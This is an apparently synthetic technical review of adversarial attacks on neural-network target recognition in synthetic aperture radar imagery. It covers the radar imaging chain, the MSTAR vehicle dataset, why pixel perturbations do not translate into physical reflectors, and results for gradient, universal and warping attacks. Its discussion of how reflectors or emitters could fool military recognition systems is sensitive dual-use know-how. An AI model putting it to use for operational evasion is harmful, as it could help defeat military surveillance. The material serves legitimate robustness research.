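# Physical adversarial examples for radar imagery: why attacks on pixels do not carry over to the radar's imaging process

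## How a radar image is made and what it means to attack it

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. It transmits microwave pulses and combines the echoes recorded at many positions along the flight path into one high-resolution image. Because the radar provides its own illumination and microwaves pass through cloud, it can produce images at night and in bad weather. Military reconnaissance drove the development of the early systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Commercial operators now fly constellations of SAR satellites. According to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), Capella Space was operating 7 in June 2025 and ICEYE was operating 48.

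SAR images are hard for people to interpret, and large numbers of them may need to be interpreted quickly. Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses an algorithm to assign a class, such as a type of vehicle, to a target in the image. Over the past decade, deep neural networks have become the main method for this task, but someone who can edit the image file can often make a network assign the wrong class by adding a small, carefully computed change. An adversary in the field has no access to the file. He can place objects around the vehicle, alter its surface or transmit his own signals, but the effects must pass through the radar and its signal processing before they reach the network.

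### From pulse to pixel

A radar can separate two neighbouring objects along its flight path only if its antenna is long compared with the wavelength. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite working at a wavelength of about 5 cm would need an antenna some 4,250 m long to achieve a resolution of 10 m. Synthetic aperture radar instead carries a short antenna along the path and combines its recordings as if they came from the parts of one long antenna. *A Tutorial on Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Moreira, Prats-Iraola and colleagues, 2013) gives an airborne example with a 3 m antenna in X-band, where wavelengths are around 3 cm. At a distance of 5 km, the synthetic aperture improves the resolution from 50 m to 1.5 m.

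What happens to a single pulse is easiest to follow with numbers. Lemeire and colleagues simulate a radar whose centre frequency and bandwidth come from the metadata of MSTAR, the field's standard dataset, and whose speed and pulse length they estimated from comparable systems. It flies at 50 m/s, 4.5 to 5 km from the target, and transmits 1,200 pulses a second. Each pulse is a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily while it lasts:

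$$E(t) = A\cos\!\Big(2\pi t\,\big(f_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}Kt\big)\Big), \qquad -\tfrac{T}{2} \le t \le \tfrac{T}{2}$$

Here $A$ is the amplitude, $f_0$ is the centre frequency (9.6 GHz) and $K$ is the rate at which the frequency rises. Time $t$ is measured from the middle of the pulse, which lasts $T = 5$ microseconds and sweeps a bandwidth $B = KT$ of 591 MHz.

The vehicle and the ground around it scatter the pulse, and a little of the energy returns to the antenna after a delay of $2r/c$, where $r$ is the distance and $c$ the speed of light. At 4.5 km the delay is 30 microseconds. The echo has an amplitude and a phase (the position of the wave within its cycle). Both depend on the shape and material of the scatterer, and the phase also depends on its distance through the term $-4\pi r/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At 9.6 GHz the wavelength is about 3.1 cm, so moving a scatterer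 8 mm further from the radar shifts the phase of its echo by about half a cycle.

On reception the radar mixes the echo with its own carrier wave and filters out the high frequencies. This step, called demodulation, leaves a series of complex numbers, each recording an amplitude and a phase. The samples from one pulse form one line of a matrix, and the next pulse, transmitted 4 cm further along the path, supplies the next line. Nobody could recognise a vehicle in this matrix, because the echo of a single bolt lasts as long as the pulse, which corresponds to 750 m of distance, and recurs in thousands of lines.

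Focusing gathers it up again, first in range, the direction away from the radar. The processor correlates each line with a copy of the transmitted chirp (a matched filter), and this squeezes the 5-microsecond echo into a spike about $1/B$ long. Two scatterers show up as two spikes if their distances differ by at least

$$\delta_r = \frac{c}{2B}$$

which for 591 MHz is about 25 cm. The factor 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, put the resolution of the real MSTAR images at one foot, or 30 cm. Some such gap is to be expected, as the weighting that processors apply to clean up an image also widens its spikes.

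The second step works in azimuth, the direction of flight. As the radar passes a fixed point on the ground, its distance to the point shrinks and then grows, roughly as a parabola, and the phase of the point's echo follows the same curve from pulse to pulse. This parabolic phase forms a second, much slower chirp, which a second matched filter compresses. The filter has to change with range because the parabola is more sharply curved for near points than for far ones. The processor must also correct for echoes that drift from one range cell to the next during the pass. The range-Doppler algorithm is a standard procedure for all this.

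MSTAR's radar worked in spotlight mode, in which the antenna turns to keep the same patch of ground in its beam. Azimuth resolution then depends on the range of angles from which the radar views the patch. Peng and colleagues use 0.051 radians, about 3 degrees, and their formula gives a resolution of about 31 cm. At the speed and distance in Lemeire and colleagues' simulation, covering that angle takes about 240 m of flight, or just under five seconds and nearly 6,000 pulses. Each pixel is therefore a sum of thousands of echoes, and the imaging is called "coherent" because the processor aligns their phases before adding them.

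Each pixel of the focused image is still a complex number. Magnitude detection keeps the size of each number and drops its phase, and the result looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph. Before classification, Peng and colleagues scale the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and crop each 128 by 128 image to its central 88 by 88 pixels. The network then computes a score for every class and assigns the image to the class with the highest score.

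### How a radar image differs from a photograph

A radar image of a single metal ball on a plain that reflected no radar waves would show a bright spot about as wide as the resolution, with a cross of fainter spots extending from it in range and azimuth. This pattern is the point spread function (Moreira and colleagues call it the impulse response function), and the fainter spots are its sidelobes. Applying a weighting function during focusing reduces the sidelobes. Lemeire and colleagues aim for −30 dB, a thousandth of the peak's power, but a strong reflector can still leave visible arms across the surrounding image. Man-made structures are often strong reflectors because flat faces that meet at right angles form a corner reflector, which sends the wave back towards its source. The Alaska Satellite Facility notes that buildings and bridges show up as bright spots for this reason.

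In a radar image, a uniform mown field appears as a scatter of bright and dark pixels, called speckle. Each resolution cell contains many blades of grass, and their echoes add with their phases, reinforcing one another in some cells and nearly cancelling in others. According to Moreira and colleagues, the intensity follows an exponential distribution, so about one cell in ten returns less than a tenth of the average. Transmitting more power does not reduce this variation, because it brightens all the cells in proportion. Unlike receiver noise, speckle repeats if the radar images the scene again under identical conditions, as NASA points out.

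A tank blocks the radar beam from reaching a patch of ground behind it. No echo comes from that patch, so it appears in the image as a dark area called the radar shadow. The lower the radar's angle above the horizon, the longer the shadow. A vehicle 2.5 m high casts a shadow about 9 m long when the beam comes in 15 degrees below the horizontal. That is longer than many vehicles, and the shadow's outline carries information about the vehicle's shape. Dark areas can also be calm water or other smooth surfaces, which reflect the pulse away from the antenna, according to NASA's guidance on reading radar images.

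The aspect angle is the direction from which the radar views the target. It combines the azimuth angle (which side of the vehicle faces the radar) and the incidence angle, measured from the vertical. Some papers give the depression angle instead, and on flat ground the incidence and depression angles add up to 90 degrees. The Alaska Satellite Facility's images of cities show how much the direction matters. Buildings exactly perpendicular to the line of flight shine very brightly, while neighbouring buildings of the same brick on a slanting street do not. Similarly, turning a vehicle by a few degrees can make some bright points vanish and others appear.

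### Adversarial examples

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true class and $f$ the classifier. An adversarial example is an altered image $x + \delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \varepsilon$$

The perturbation $\delta$ has the same format as the image, and $\varepsilon$ limits its size, which is measured according to the subscript $p$. With $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and with $p = 0$, it applies to the number of changed pixels. Most methods find $\delta$ by computing how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, then changing the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error.

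The size of the perturbation has to be limited, because otherwise replacing a picture of a tank with a picture of a truck would count as an attack. In research on photographs, the limit approximates what a person would not notice. Lemeire and colleagues argue that this matters less for SAR, because people have trouble interpreting the images anyway. When the perturbation consists of physical objects, it is limited in other ways, such as by how many reflectors the attacker may place and how large they are.

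The adversary's knowledge matters as much as his budget. In a white-box attack, he has the network and its weights, so he can compute the gradients directly. In a black-box attack, he does not, so he usually trains a surrogate network, builds the perturbation on it, and hopes that the perturbation also works on the unknown network. Physical attacks also depend on what he knows about the radar, which these two terms do not cover. Lemeire and colleagues object that earlier physical attacks assumed an adversary who knows the aspect angles in advance. They drop that assumption but still assume that he knows the radar's technical specifications.

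"Transfer" has two meanings in this field. Transfer across models means that a perturbation built on a surrogate network also fools a different network. Papers that report "transferability" nearly always mean this. Transfer to the physical world means that a perturbation designed on pixels still works when somebody has to produce it through the imaging chain, with real or simulated echoes. A perturbation that fools every network in a laboratory might not correspond to any object that someone could build.

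The usual measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. Definitions differ in how they treat images that the model already got wrong before the attack. Lemeire and colleagues count only images that the model originally classified correctly, and they average over the classes. Peng and colleagues divide by all evaluated images. With their formula alone, an attack that does nothing would have a fooling rate of 3.7 percent on one of their networks, which has an accuracy of 96.3 percent. They avoid this by testing on 1,000 images, a hundred per class, that all eight of their networks classify correctly. This makes the comparison fair but removes the borderline images, on which the networks are probably easiest to fool.

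### MSTAR

Most of the evidence rests on one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which came from a 1990s programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The images were taken by an airborne X-band radar from Sandia National Laboratory that transmitted and received horizontally polarised waves (HH). The ten classes are ground vehicles, mostly of Soviet design: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four armoured carriers and reconnaissance vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), the self-propelled gun 2S1 (which Peng and colleagues list as a rocket launcher), the air-defence vehicle ZSU-234, the truck ZIL-131 and the bulldozer D7.

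For each class in MSTAR, the radar viewed the same scene from all sides, in azimuth steps of roughly one degree. The standard split has 2,747 training images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and 2,425 test images taken at 15 degrees. Lemeire and colleagues chose MSTAR over newer collections because they needed repeated views of one scene from many angles. But its pixel values are on an arbitrary scale, so in a simulated attack the strength of an added reflector relative to the vehicle is partly a matter of choice. Lemeire and colleagues set the strength so that their reflector, viewed head-on, reaches half the average peak brightness of the targets.

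Networks classify these images very accurately. The eight that Peng and colleagues trained on the standard split score between 96.3 and 98.1 percent. AConvNet, a network designed for SAR, has only about 300,000 parameters but ties for the highest score with a network that has 129 million. Lemeire and colleagues report 98.8 to 99.7 percent for five networks, but they divided the dataset 70/20/10 into training, validation and test images, which makes the test easier if views a degree apart can fall in both the training and test sets. Accuracy this high can drop a long way under attack, but it is weak evidence of how the same networks would perform on unfamiliar ground.

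### Where a perturbation can enter the chain

Write $S$ for the scene and $O$ for the whole imaging chain, so that the classifier receives $x = O(S)$. An attack on the file produces $f(O(S) + \delta)$. An attack in the field produces $f(O(S + s))$, where $s$ is some change to the scene. The literature uses the word "physical" for a good deal that lies between the two. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, complain that many studies apply scattering physics to finished images without building it into the imaging process, and they call the result "pseudo-physical". With a further distinction between simulation and measurement, there are four levels:

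1. A digital attack changes the numbers in the stored image. It requires access to the model's input and bypasses the radar altogether.
2. A scattering-model overlay adds to a recorded image the computed image of a few extra scattering centres, small parts of a target that each account for one strong, localised return. The attack of Peng and colleagues is of this kind.
3. A simulated physical attack introduces the change earlier, as a simulated echo or as an alteration to a simulated scene, and then computes the imaging. Lemeire and colleagues calculate the echo of metal corner reflectors for each viewing direction, demodulate it and focus it.
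4. A measured physical attack puts real objects or signals in front of a real radar.

The border between the second and third levels is not sharp. Peng and colleagues also form their overlay from a response over frequency and angle, while Lemeire and colleagues model the echo but still add the focused result to a recorded MSTAR image. Almost no work reaches the fourth level. Lemeire and colleagues write that they found no validated end-to-end demonstration in flight, and they call their own work a "simulated physical adversarial attack".

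## Why a change to pixels has no direct counterpart in the scene

An attacker who wants to fool a camera can compute a pattern on a photograph, print it and stick it to a road sign, and the camera will reproduce it more or less as printed. Peng and colleagues list the physical attacks that researchers have built for cameras, including stickers, patterned glasses, laser beams, infrared light, and changes of shape or material designed with a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a scene and computes how each pixel responds to a change in it. They conclude that none of these carries over directly to SAR, because the imaging mechanism is different. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-oriented adversarial attacks on SAR image target recognition*, write that imaging equations alone govern a SAR image, whereas a photograph follows the principle of "what-you-see-is-what-you-get".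 Both statements are right, but neither specifies which part of the imaging process hinders the attacker, or by how much.

### Light adds without phase, echoes add with it

A camera pixel records how much light arrives from a small patch of the sign. The light waves from neighbouring points have no fixed phase relation, so their intensities add and never cancel. The photograph is roughly $Hr$, where $r$ is the share of light that each point reflects and $H$ is a blur without negative weights, so darker ink gives a darker pixel. Agarwal, Sugavanam and Ertin (2020), in *Sparse Signal Models for Data Augmentation in Deep Learning ATR*, note that most natural surfaces are rough at visible wavelengths and scatter light diffusely, which is why a printed pattern looks much the same from many sides. Microwave wavelengths are tens of thousands of times longer, and the same surfaces tend to reflect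 them like a mirror. Someone attacking a camera still has to allow for printing errors, changing light and oblique views, but can start from a rough correspondence between ink and pixels.

For a radar image, let $O$ now stand for the imaging chain only as far as the focused complex image, before magnitude detection. Let $s$ be the complex reflectivity of the scene, that is, the amplitude and phase that each point gives to its echo. The stored image is then

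$$I = |O(s)|$$

and if the attacker adds an object with reflectivity $p$, it becomes

$$I' = |O(s) + O(p)|$$

The sum appears inside the bars because every step in $O$ is linear. Echoes add at the antenna, and demodulating and focusing their sum gives the same result as processing each echo separately and then adding the results. Lemeire and colleagues use the same addition and call it an approximation. It doesn't account for waves that bounce between the new object and the vehicle, or for the object hiding part of the vehicle.

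An attack on the image file adds $\delta$ to the magnitude, after the phase has been discarded. At a pixel where the original scene contributes the complex number $a$ and a new object contributes $b$, the physical change is $|a+b|-|a|$. The size of this change never exceeds $|b|$, but both its size and its sign depend on $a$, so the same object changes each image differently. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) mentions the option of discarding the phase to leave a greyscale image. An attacker who works from such images knows $|a|$ but not the phase of $a$, so he cannot calculate the change or tell whether his object will brighten or darken a given pixel.

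A worked case shows how finely this depends on position. At 9.6 GHz, moving an object a quarter of a wavelength (7.8 mm) further from the radar reverses the phase of its echo. Suppose that the vehicle contributes an amplitude of 1 to some pixel and the object contributes 0.1, which is a hundredth of the power. If the two differ in phase by $\theta$, the pixel's new value is

$$|1 + 0.1\,e^{i\theta}| = \sqrt{1.01 + 0.2\cos\theta}$$

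When the object's echo is in phase with the scattering centre's, the combined amplitude is 1.1, an increase of 10 percent. Moving the object back by 3.9 mm gives 1.005, an increase of half a percent, which would be indistinguishable from noise. At 7.8 mm from the original position, the amplitude is 0.9, a decrease of 10 percent. To keep the phase within an eighth of a cycle of the intended value, the attacker must place the object to within 2 mm along the line of sight, relative to the scattering centre on the vehicle. The attacker must also know the scattering centre's position equally well, and a tracked vehicle on soft ground probably settles by more than 2 mm.

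The effect of a strong echo depends much less on its phase. If $|b|$ is more than twice $|a|$, the pixel gets brighter whatever the phase, and if $|b|$ is five times $|a|$, the new value is between four and six times the old one. A corner reflector on open grass can easily produce an echo this strong relative to the grass. The phase matters most where an attacker wants to change a bright part of the vehicle slightly, and most attacks on stored images consist of slight changes all over the picture.

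By the same arithmetic, one step in the overlay of Peng and colleagues is weak. They add the magnitude image of their computed scatterers to the magnitude image from MSTAR, and justify this in a footnote by the linearity of the Fourier transform. That linearity holds for the complex images. Once the magnitudes have been taken, the sum at each pixel is $|a|+|b|$, which is the brightest result that any phase could give. The overlay can therefore never darken a pixel, whereas a real scatterer of the same strength sometimes would. The error is small for a strong scatterer on weakly reflecting ground, but for a weak scatterer on the vehicle, the overlay can brighten a pixel that should get darker.

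### Neighbouring pixels are not independent

A radar transmits a limited range of frequencies and views the scene from a limited range of angles. *Fourier Analysis, Computing, and Image Formation for Spotlight Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2019) shows that the demodulated recordings of a radar like MSTAR's approximate Fourier coefficients of the scene. A Fourier coefficient measures how strongly the scene contains a regular ripple of a particular spacing and direction. The signal travels to the scene and back, so the relevant spacing is half a wavelength, about 1.5 cm near 10 GHz. With its bandwidth of 0.59 GHz, MSTAR's radar measures only ripples of roughly 62 to 66 per metre along its line of sight. A smooth metal plate that faces away from the radar contains hardly any such ripple except at its edges, so it looks dark, however large it is.

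The limited band produces a point spread function in the image. *Non-Common Band SAR Interferometry via Compressive Sensing* (2020) writes it as a sinc function in range and another in azimuth, convolved with the true reflectivity. Every scatterer, natural or added, appears with this footprint, including its sidelobes. An attacker can choose where the footprint appears and how strong it is, but not its shape, which depends on the radar.

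How tightly this ties the pixels together depends on how densely they sample the footprint. Peng and colleagues derived settings for MSTAR from its files. They compute 85 by 85 frequency samples, weight them, surround them with zeros to make 128 by 128, and transform the result into an image. With their formulas, the pixels are about 17 cm apart in range and 20 cm apart in azimuth, which is closer than the resolution of one foot. (Lemeire and colleagues list 30 cm for their simulation, as if the pixels were as far apart as the resolution.)

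Now suppose that a digital attack changes one pixel of the complex image and leaves the rest alone. A single-pixel spike contains all 16,384 spatial frequencies of a 128 by 128 image in equal measure. Only 7,225 of them, or 44 percent, lie in the band that Peng and colleagues assume. The closest thing to the spike that the radar could produce is a blob with 44 percent of its height. Along a row or column, the value $n$ pixels from the centre, relative to the peak, is

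$$\frac{\sin(85\pi n/128)}{85\,\sin(\pi n/128)}$$

A scatterer that produces a spike at one pixel also gives the next pixel 42 percent of the peak, and the one after it 21 percent with the sign reversed. A stronger scatterer can restore the height of the spike, but it raises the neighbours in proportion. No object could produce a checkerboard of alternately raised and lowered pixels in the complex image, because the pattern alternates too quickly from pixel to pixel to fit within the band.

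Because the weighting that suppresses sidelobes also widens the main peak, the next pixel gets even more than 42 percent. The weighting also differs between systems. Peng and colleagues use −35 dB for MSTAR, which limits a sidelobe to 1.8 percent of the peak's amplitude. According to *ICEYE microsatellite SAR constellation status update* (2021), ICEYE applied no weighting to its complex products and suppressed sidelobes in its magnitude products to −17 dB or better, which is at most about 14 percent of the peak's amplitude. The same reflector would therefore have left different marks around it depending on which product the classifier received.

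If a reflector is as bright as the brightest point of the vehicle, its strongest sidelobes, at 1.8 percent of its peak brightness, reach four or five grey levels on a scale of 255. When Peng and colleagues compared their overlay with digital attacks that limit the change at every pixel, they set that limit at between 0.8 and 1.4 levels. The unintended sidelobes of one physical reflector can therefore be larger than the largest change such an attack is allowed to make to any pixel.

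The band limit applies to the complex image, but the classifier usually receives magnitudes, and taking the magnitude widens the spectrum. Squaring an image, for example, convolves its spectrum with itself, so a band of 85 samples becomes 169, more than the 128 that the grid can hold. A magnitude image can therefore contain ripples that the complex image could not, including the checkerboard. A weaker argument from counting still applies. The radar's 7,225 complex coefficients amount to 14,450 real numbers, fewer than the image's 16,384 pixel values, so almost all conceivable pixel patterns still cannot be produced. This result depends on the assumed size of the band. With 100 by 100 coefficients there would be 20,000 real numbers, and the count would not rule out any pattern. Anyone who claims that the band limit forbids a particular perturbation of a magnitude image has to show it for that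 perturbation.

### Shadows

An attacker can brighten the shadow behind a vehicle in a stored image as freely as any other pixels, and has good reason to, since the shadow's outline helps to identify the vehicle. But a reflector placed in the shadow on the ground receives no pulse and sends nothing back. Lemeire and colleagues raise this objection to the method of Peng and colleagues, which starts its search for scatterer positions on the target and in its shadow. They say that such an attack is not guaranteed to be physically realisable.

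An attacker cannot choose a pixel in a radar shadow and fill it in, however strong his reflector is. An object tall enough to rise above the edge of the shadow would be hit by the beam, but the processor would place it somewhat closer to the radar than it stands, because its top is nearer to the antenna than its base. Sidelobes from a reflector elsewhere can also spill into the shadow, but they don't let the attacker pick which pixel to fill.

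### One object, many views

An attacker with access to the image files can compute a new perturbation for each image, but a physical object stays the same while the radar moves, and its contribution to the image changes with the aspect angle. Lemeire and colleagues count 1,164 MSTAR images of the 2S1 self-propelled gun at four incidence angles. Each image is 88 by 88 pixels, so a digital attacker can adjust about nine million values. The four reflectors in Lemeire and colleagues' simulation have thirteen adjustable values: a position and tilt for each reflector, and one compass direction that sets the direction of all four.

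A single pixel pattern for all images, called a universal perturbation, does not solve this either. The pattern stays fixed in the frame, whereas an object beside a vehicle moves around the frame with the vehicle and changes in brightness as the viewing direction changes. Lemeire and colleagues expect a strong return from a corner reflector over about 90 degrees of azimuth, and in one sequence of their simulated images, a reflector disappears and another replaces it within 11 degrees.

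Weak echoes change much faster, because their phase relation to the vehicle depends on the angle. A scattering centre on the vehicle and a small added object can lie in the same resolution cell, 31 cm apart in azimuth. Turning the line of sight by 1.5 degrees then changes the difference in their distances from the radar by about 7.8 mm, which reverses their relative phase. MSTAR's views are about one degree apart, so an object that darkens a bright point in one image can brighten it a view or two later. An attacker who relies on cancellation would need a new object for every degree or two of azimuth.

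Agarwal and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this behaviour matters to recognition networks. They wanted extra training images for MSTAR, and instead of shifting or interpolating pictures they went back to the complex data. They modelled the radar signal at frequency $f$, azimuth $\theta$ and elevation $\phi$ as a sum over point scatterers:

$$s(f;\theta,\phi) = \sum_k h_k(\theta,\phi)\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{j4\pi f\cos\phi}{c}\,(x_k\cos\theta + y_k\sin\theta)\Big)$$

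Here $h_k$ is the strength of scatterer $k$, which varies smoothly with the angle, $(x_k, y_k)$ is its position, and the exponential is its phase. From the fitted model they computed images at slightly different azimuths and images shifted by fractions of a pixel. Such small shifts make bright points flicker, an effect called scintillation that ordinary image interpolation does not reproduce. With one thirty-second of the training images, their method reduced the test error by more than 42 percent compared with mirror images and whole-pixel shifts. This reduction reflects both the new angles and the fractional shifts, so it cannot be attributed to scintillation alone. Still, the networks evidently learned something about changes in the scene that they had not learned from altered pictures.

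### Noise and the steps after the magnitude

The receiver adds noise $n$ of its own, and after magnitude detection somebody prepares the image for the classifier. If $T$ stands for that preparation, the classifier receives

$$T\big(|O(s) + O(p) + n|\big)$$

An attacker who edits the file adds $\delta$ after all or most of this. These changes can be tiny because nothing disturbs them afterwards. In tests by Peng and colleagues, simple smoothing filters undid almost all of the tiniest ones. A physical change has to be large enough to survive the entire expression.

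$T$ differs between laboratories and can considerably alter the size of a change. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) uses the logarithm of the magnitude for MSTAR. On that scale, a 10 percent rise in amplitude adds 0.8 dB to bright and dim pixels alike, so a sidelobe that nobody would notice on the vehicle can stand out in the shadow. Another common step divides the image by its brightest pixel. If a reflector is twice as bright as anything on the vehicle, this halves the values of all the other pixels. Peng and colleagues show this effect and avoid it by cutting off values above 1 instead.

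This last example helps the attacker. He dims the picture of the entire vehicle with one object, whereas he would have to change nearly every pixel to do the same on the stored image. The steps in $T$ do not always weaken a physical attack, and the attacker may not know which of them his opponent uses.

Resizing further widens the gap between the image file and the scene. Seven of the eight networks that Peng and colleagues tested take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, which the software interpolates from 88 by 88. Someone who attacks the network's input directly can then adjust 50,176 values that came from 7,744 pixels, which were already correlated with one another. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists tests that coarsen the resolution of the MSTAR images from 0.3 m to as much as 0.7 m. At 0.7 m, less than a fifth of the spatial frequencies remain,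 and any part of a perturbation that lay in the others is lost.

### How far the argument reaches

No one can build passive objects that reproduce an arbitrary pixel pattern, however well the pattern fools a network. This follows from the imaging equation, at least for complex images, and phase, shadow and viewing angle make it fairly certain for magnitude images too. But the equation does not show that physical attacks on SAR must be weak.

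An attacker can start from objects, compute their images, and search for any $p$ that makes the classifier mislabel $|O(s)+O(p)|$, without having to reproduce a particular pixel pattern. Objects can produce only a small fraction of all pixel patterns, but that fraction includes images from the wrong classes, because every class in MSTAR consists of images of real objects. Cui and colleagues report that added scatterers reduced a classifier's accuracy from 100 to 14.4 percent. Both the images and the attack were simulated, so the result is not evidence about a radar in flight, but it shows that perturbations built from a physical model can be effective if the simulation is accurate.

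A rough calculation suggests that the band limit alone weakens an attack only modestly. If a network were equally sensitive to all spatial frequencies, and the attacker had full control within the band of 85 by 85 samples, a small perturbation confined to the band would have about two thirds of the effect of an unconstrained one of the same size (the square root of 0.44). The loss could be greater in practice, because a network trained on band-limited images has had little reason to learn sensible responses to frequencies absent from those images, and digital attacks may exploit those frequencies. Even so, the band limit looks less damaging than the need to control phase to a couple of millimetres, or to achieve with thirteen numbers what would otherwise take nine million. The most promising passive attacks are probably those that avoid fine phase control and use a few strong echoes.

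The argument also applies mostly to passive objects. Ruan and colleagues include another physical route, an emitter that transmits signals with controlled amplitude and phase. The emitter can put a return into the shadow because it does not need the radar's pulse to reach that patch of ground. It can also, in principle, control the phase of its return, which is left to chance with a fixed reflector. Its signal still passes through the radar's receiver and matched filters, so it is subject to the band limit and produces sidelobes like any other return. To cancel an echo from the vehicle, the emitter must still set its signal's phase precisely relative to the echo's, and an eighth of a cycle at 9.6 GHz lasts 13 trillionths of a second.

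## Experiments on stored radar images

Researchers first attacked radar images with methods borrowed from work on photographs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based SAR image target recognition*, called it an open question whether adversarial examples exist for SAR recognition. They ran three standard attacks against three well-known networks on public radar images, in both white-box and black-box settings, and concluded that the networks were potentially vulnerable. At about the same time, according to *TAN* (2023), Li and colleagues attacked convolutional classifiers with the fast gradient sign method and examined which factors affected its success. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, but most later attacks still build on the gradient sign step.

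In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker gives the network an image $x$ with true class $y$ and computes the loss $L$, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident of the true class. The gradient of the loss tells him, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. He then changes every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

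$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Each pixel changes only slightly, but all the changes push the loss upward. If the 4,096 pixels of a 64 by 64 image had equal influence on the loss, this step would raise the loss about 64 times as much as a typical change of the same size with random signs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with smaller changes and, after each repetition, limits each pixel's total change to $\varepsilon$.

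In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that random noise made their eleven networks err on less than 0.2 percent of the images on average, whereas PGD with full access to one of them, a ResNet-18, fooled it on 99.6 percent. The limit on the change to each pixel was 16 grey levels on a scale of 255. That is more than ten times what Peng and colleagues had allowed for digital attacks in their 2022 comparison, probably because a perturbation needs to be larger to fool networks that the attacker has never seen.

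### One pattern for many images

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains how to build a universal perturbation, which is meant to fool a network on most images. The attacker starts with an empty pattern $v$ and adds it to an image. He runs an ordinary attack on the sum to find a further change $\Delta v$, adds this to $v$, and trims the result to the permitted size. He then repeats these steps with the next image. Changes that help on only one image tend to disappear as he works through the others.

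*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (2022) extended this to an attacker with no access to the network's gradient, weights, architecture or training data. In tests on MSTAR and SARSIM, a second SAR dataset, a single pattern fooled various networks on a large fraction of the images.

In the 2024 results of Peng and colleagues, two universal perturbations built on a ResNet-18, each a single pattern applied to every image, fooled the eleven networks on 47.5 and 48.0 percent of the images on average. PGD, which computes a separate pattern for each image, reached 51.9 percent, only about four percentage points more. These images make it easier for one pattern to work, because the vehicles sit in the middle of the frame and the radar views them over only 70 degrees of azimuth. PGD is also a poor choice when the perturbation must transfer. The translation-invariant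 attack, which smooths the gradient so that the pattern depends less on exact pixel positions, reached 78.7 percent.

*TAN* pursues transfer differently, by training two networks against each other. The generator turns a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass, and the attenuator tries to make the attack fail by distorting the result. The generator has to produce images that still fool the surrogate after this distortion, on the assumption that they will then also fool unfamiliar networks. Its loss penalises the size of the perturbation instead of imposing a fixed limit on each pixel. The tests used MSTAR and six convolutional networks, each of which served in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the others. *TAN* reports better transfer than six gradient attacks, with much less computing time per image after training.

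### Fitting the attack to radar images

A gradient computed on one radar image partly follows that image's random speckle pattern. The speckle-variant attack, which Peng and colleagues include in their 2024 comparison, alters the speckle while computing the perturbation. A perturbation that still works when the speckle changes is more likely to depend on the vehicle, which is also the reasoning behind the universal perturbation. Other attacks suppress the speckle first, according to Lemeire and colleagues.

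An attack from 2023 works on the network's intermediate layers and uses the low-frequency part of the perturbed image, which carries the target's main structure. It is designed to transfer across models. Smooth changes are more likely to fit within the radar's limited band, though that alone doesn't make them physically realizable.

Some attackers alter the complex image or its spectrum instead of the grey levels. A number added to a complex pixel combines with the scene as a real echo would, but the attacker still chooses each number freely, even if no set of reflectors could produce the result. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) cites an attack that optimises a flow field in the frequency domain. A flow field specifies the location from which each point's new value is taken, so the attack rearranges the image's existing content without adding to it.

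Researchers disagree about which part of the image to attack. *ULAN* confines a universal perturbation to the target region, partly because an adversary can alter his own vehicle more easily than the field around it. Kim, Han and colleagues, of Korea University, object that a perturbation restricted to the target may overfit the surrogate and then fail on the network it is meant to fool. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, go further and argue that SAR classifiers rely too heavily on the background. They call the result "negative robustness", because a network that relies on the background can look robust against changes to the vehicle. They support this with heat maps that highlight the background more than the target, though such maps are at most suggestive.

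### Warping instead of adding

Zhang and colleagues designed their attack around this suspicion. They divide the image into a three-by-three mesh and let the attack shift a control point at the centre of each cell. The central point, on the vehicle, may move only a little, while the other eight may move further. A thin-plate spline, modelled on how a thin metal sheet bends when pushed at a few points, spreads these shifts smoothly over all the pixels. The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the shifts, so it adjusts only 18 numbers, two for each point.

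The experiments used eight networks trained on a random three quarters of MSTAR and tested on the rest. They included ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional design) and two Transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how these relate to one another. The networks classified between 96.2 and 99.7 percent of the clean test images correctly. When the attacker had full access to each network, the warp fooled the networks on an average of 78.6 percent of the images they had originally classified correctly, compared with 74.1 percent for the best rival attack. The warp's success rate ranged from 70.6 percent on ConvNeXt to 85.9 percent on the Swin Transformer.

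The tests with defences are more informative. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, cut PGD's success rate against a ResNet from 79.1 to 46.2 percent. The warp's success rate fell by only about three points, from 81.7 to 78.6 percent, because a smooth displacement hardly depends on fine detail. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, reduced the warp's success rate to 63.0 percent.

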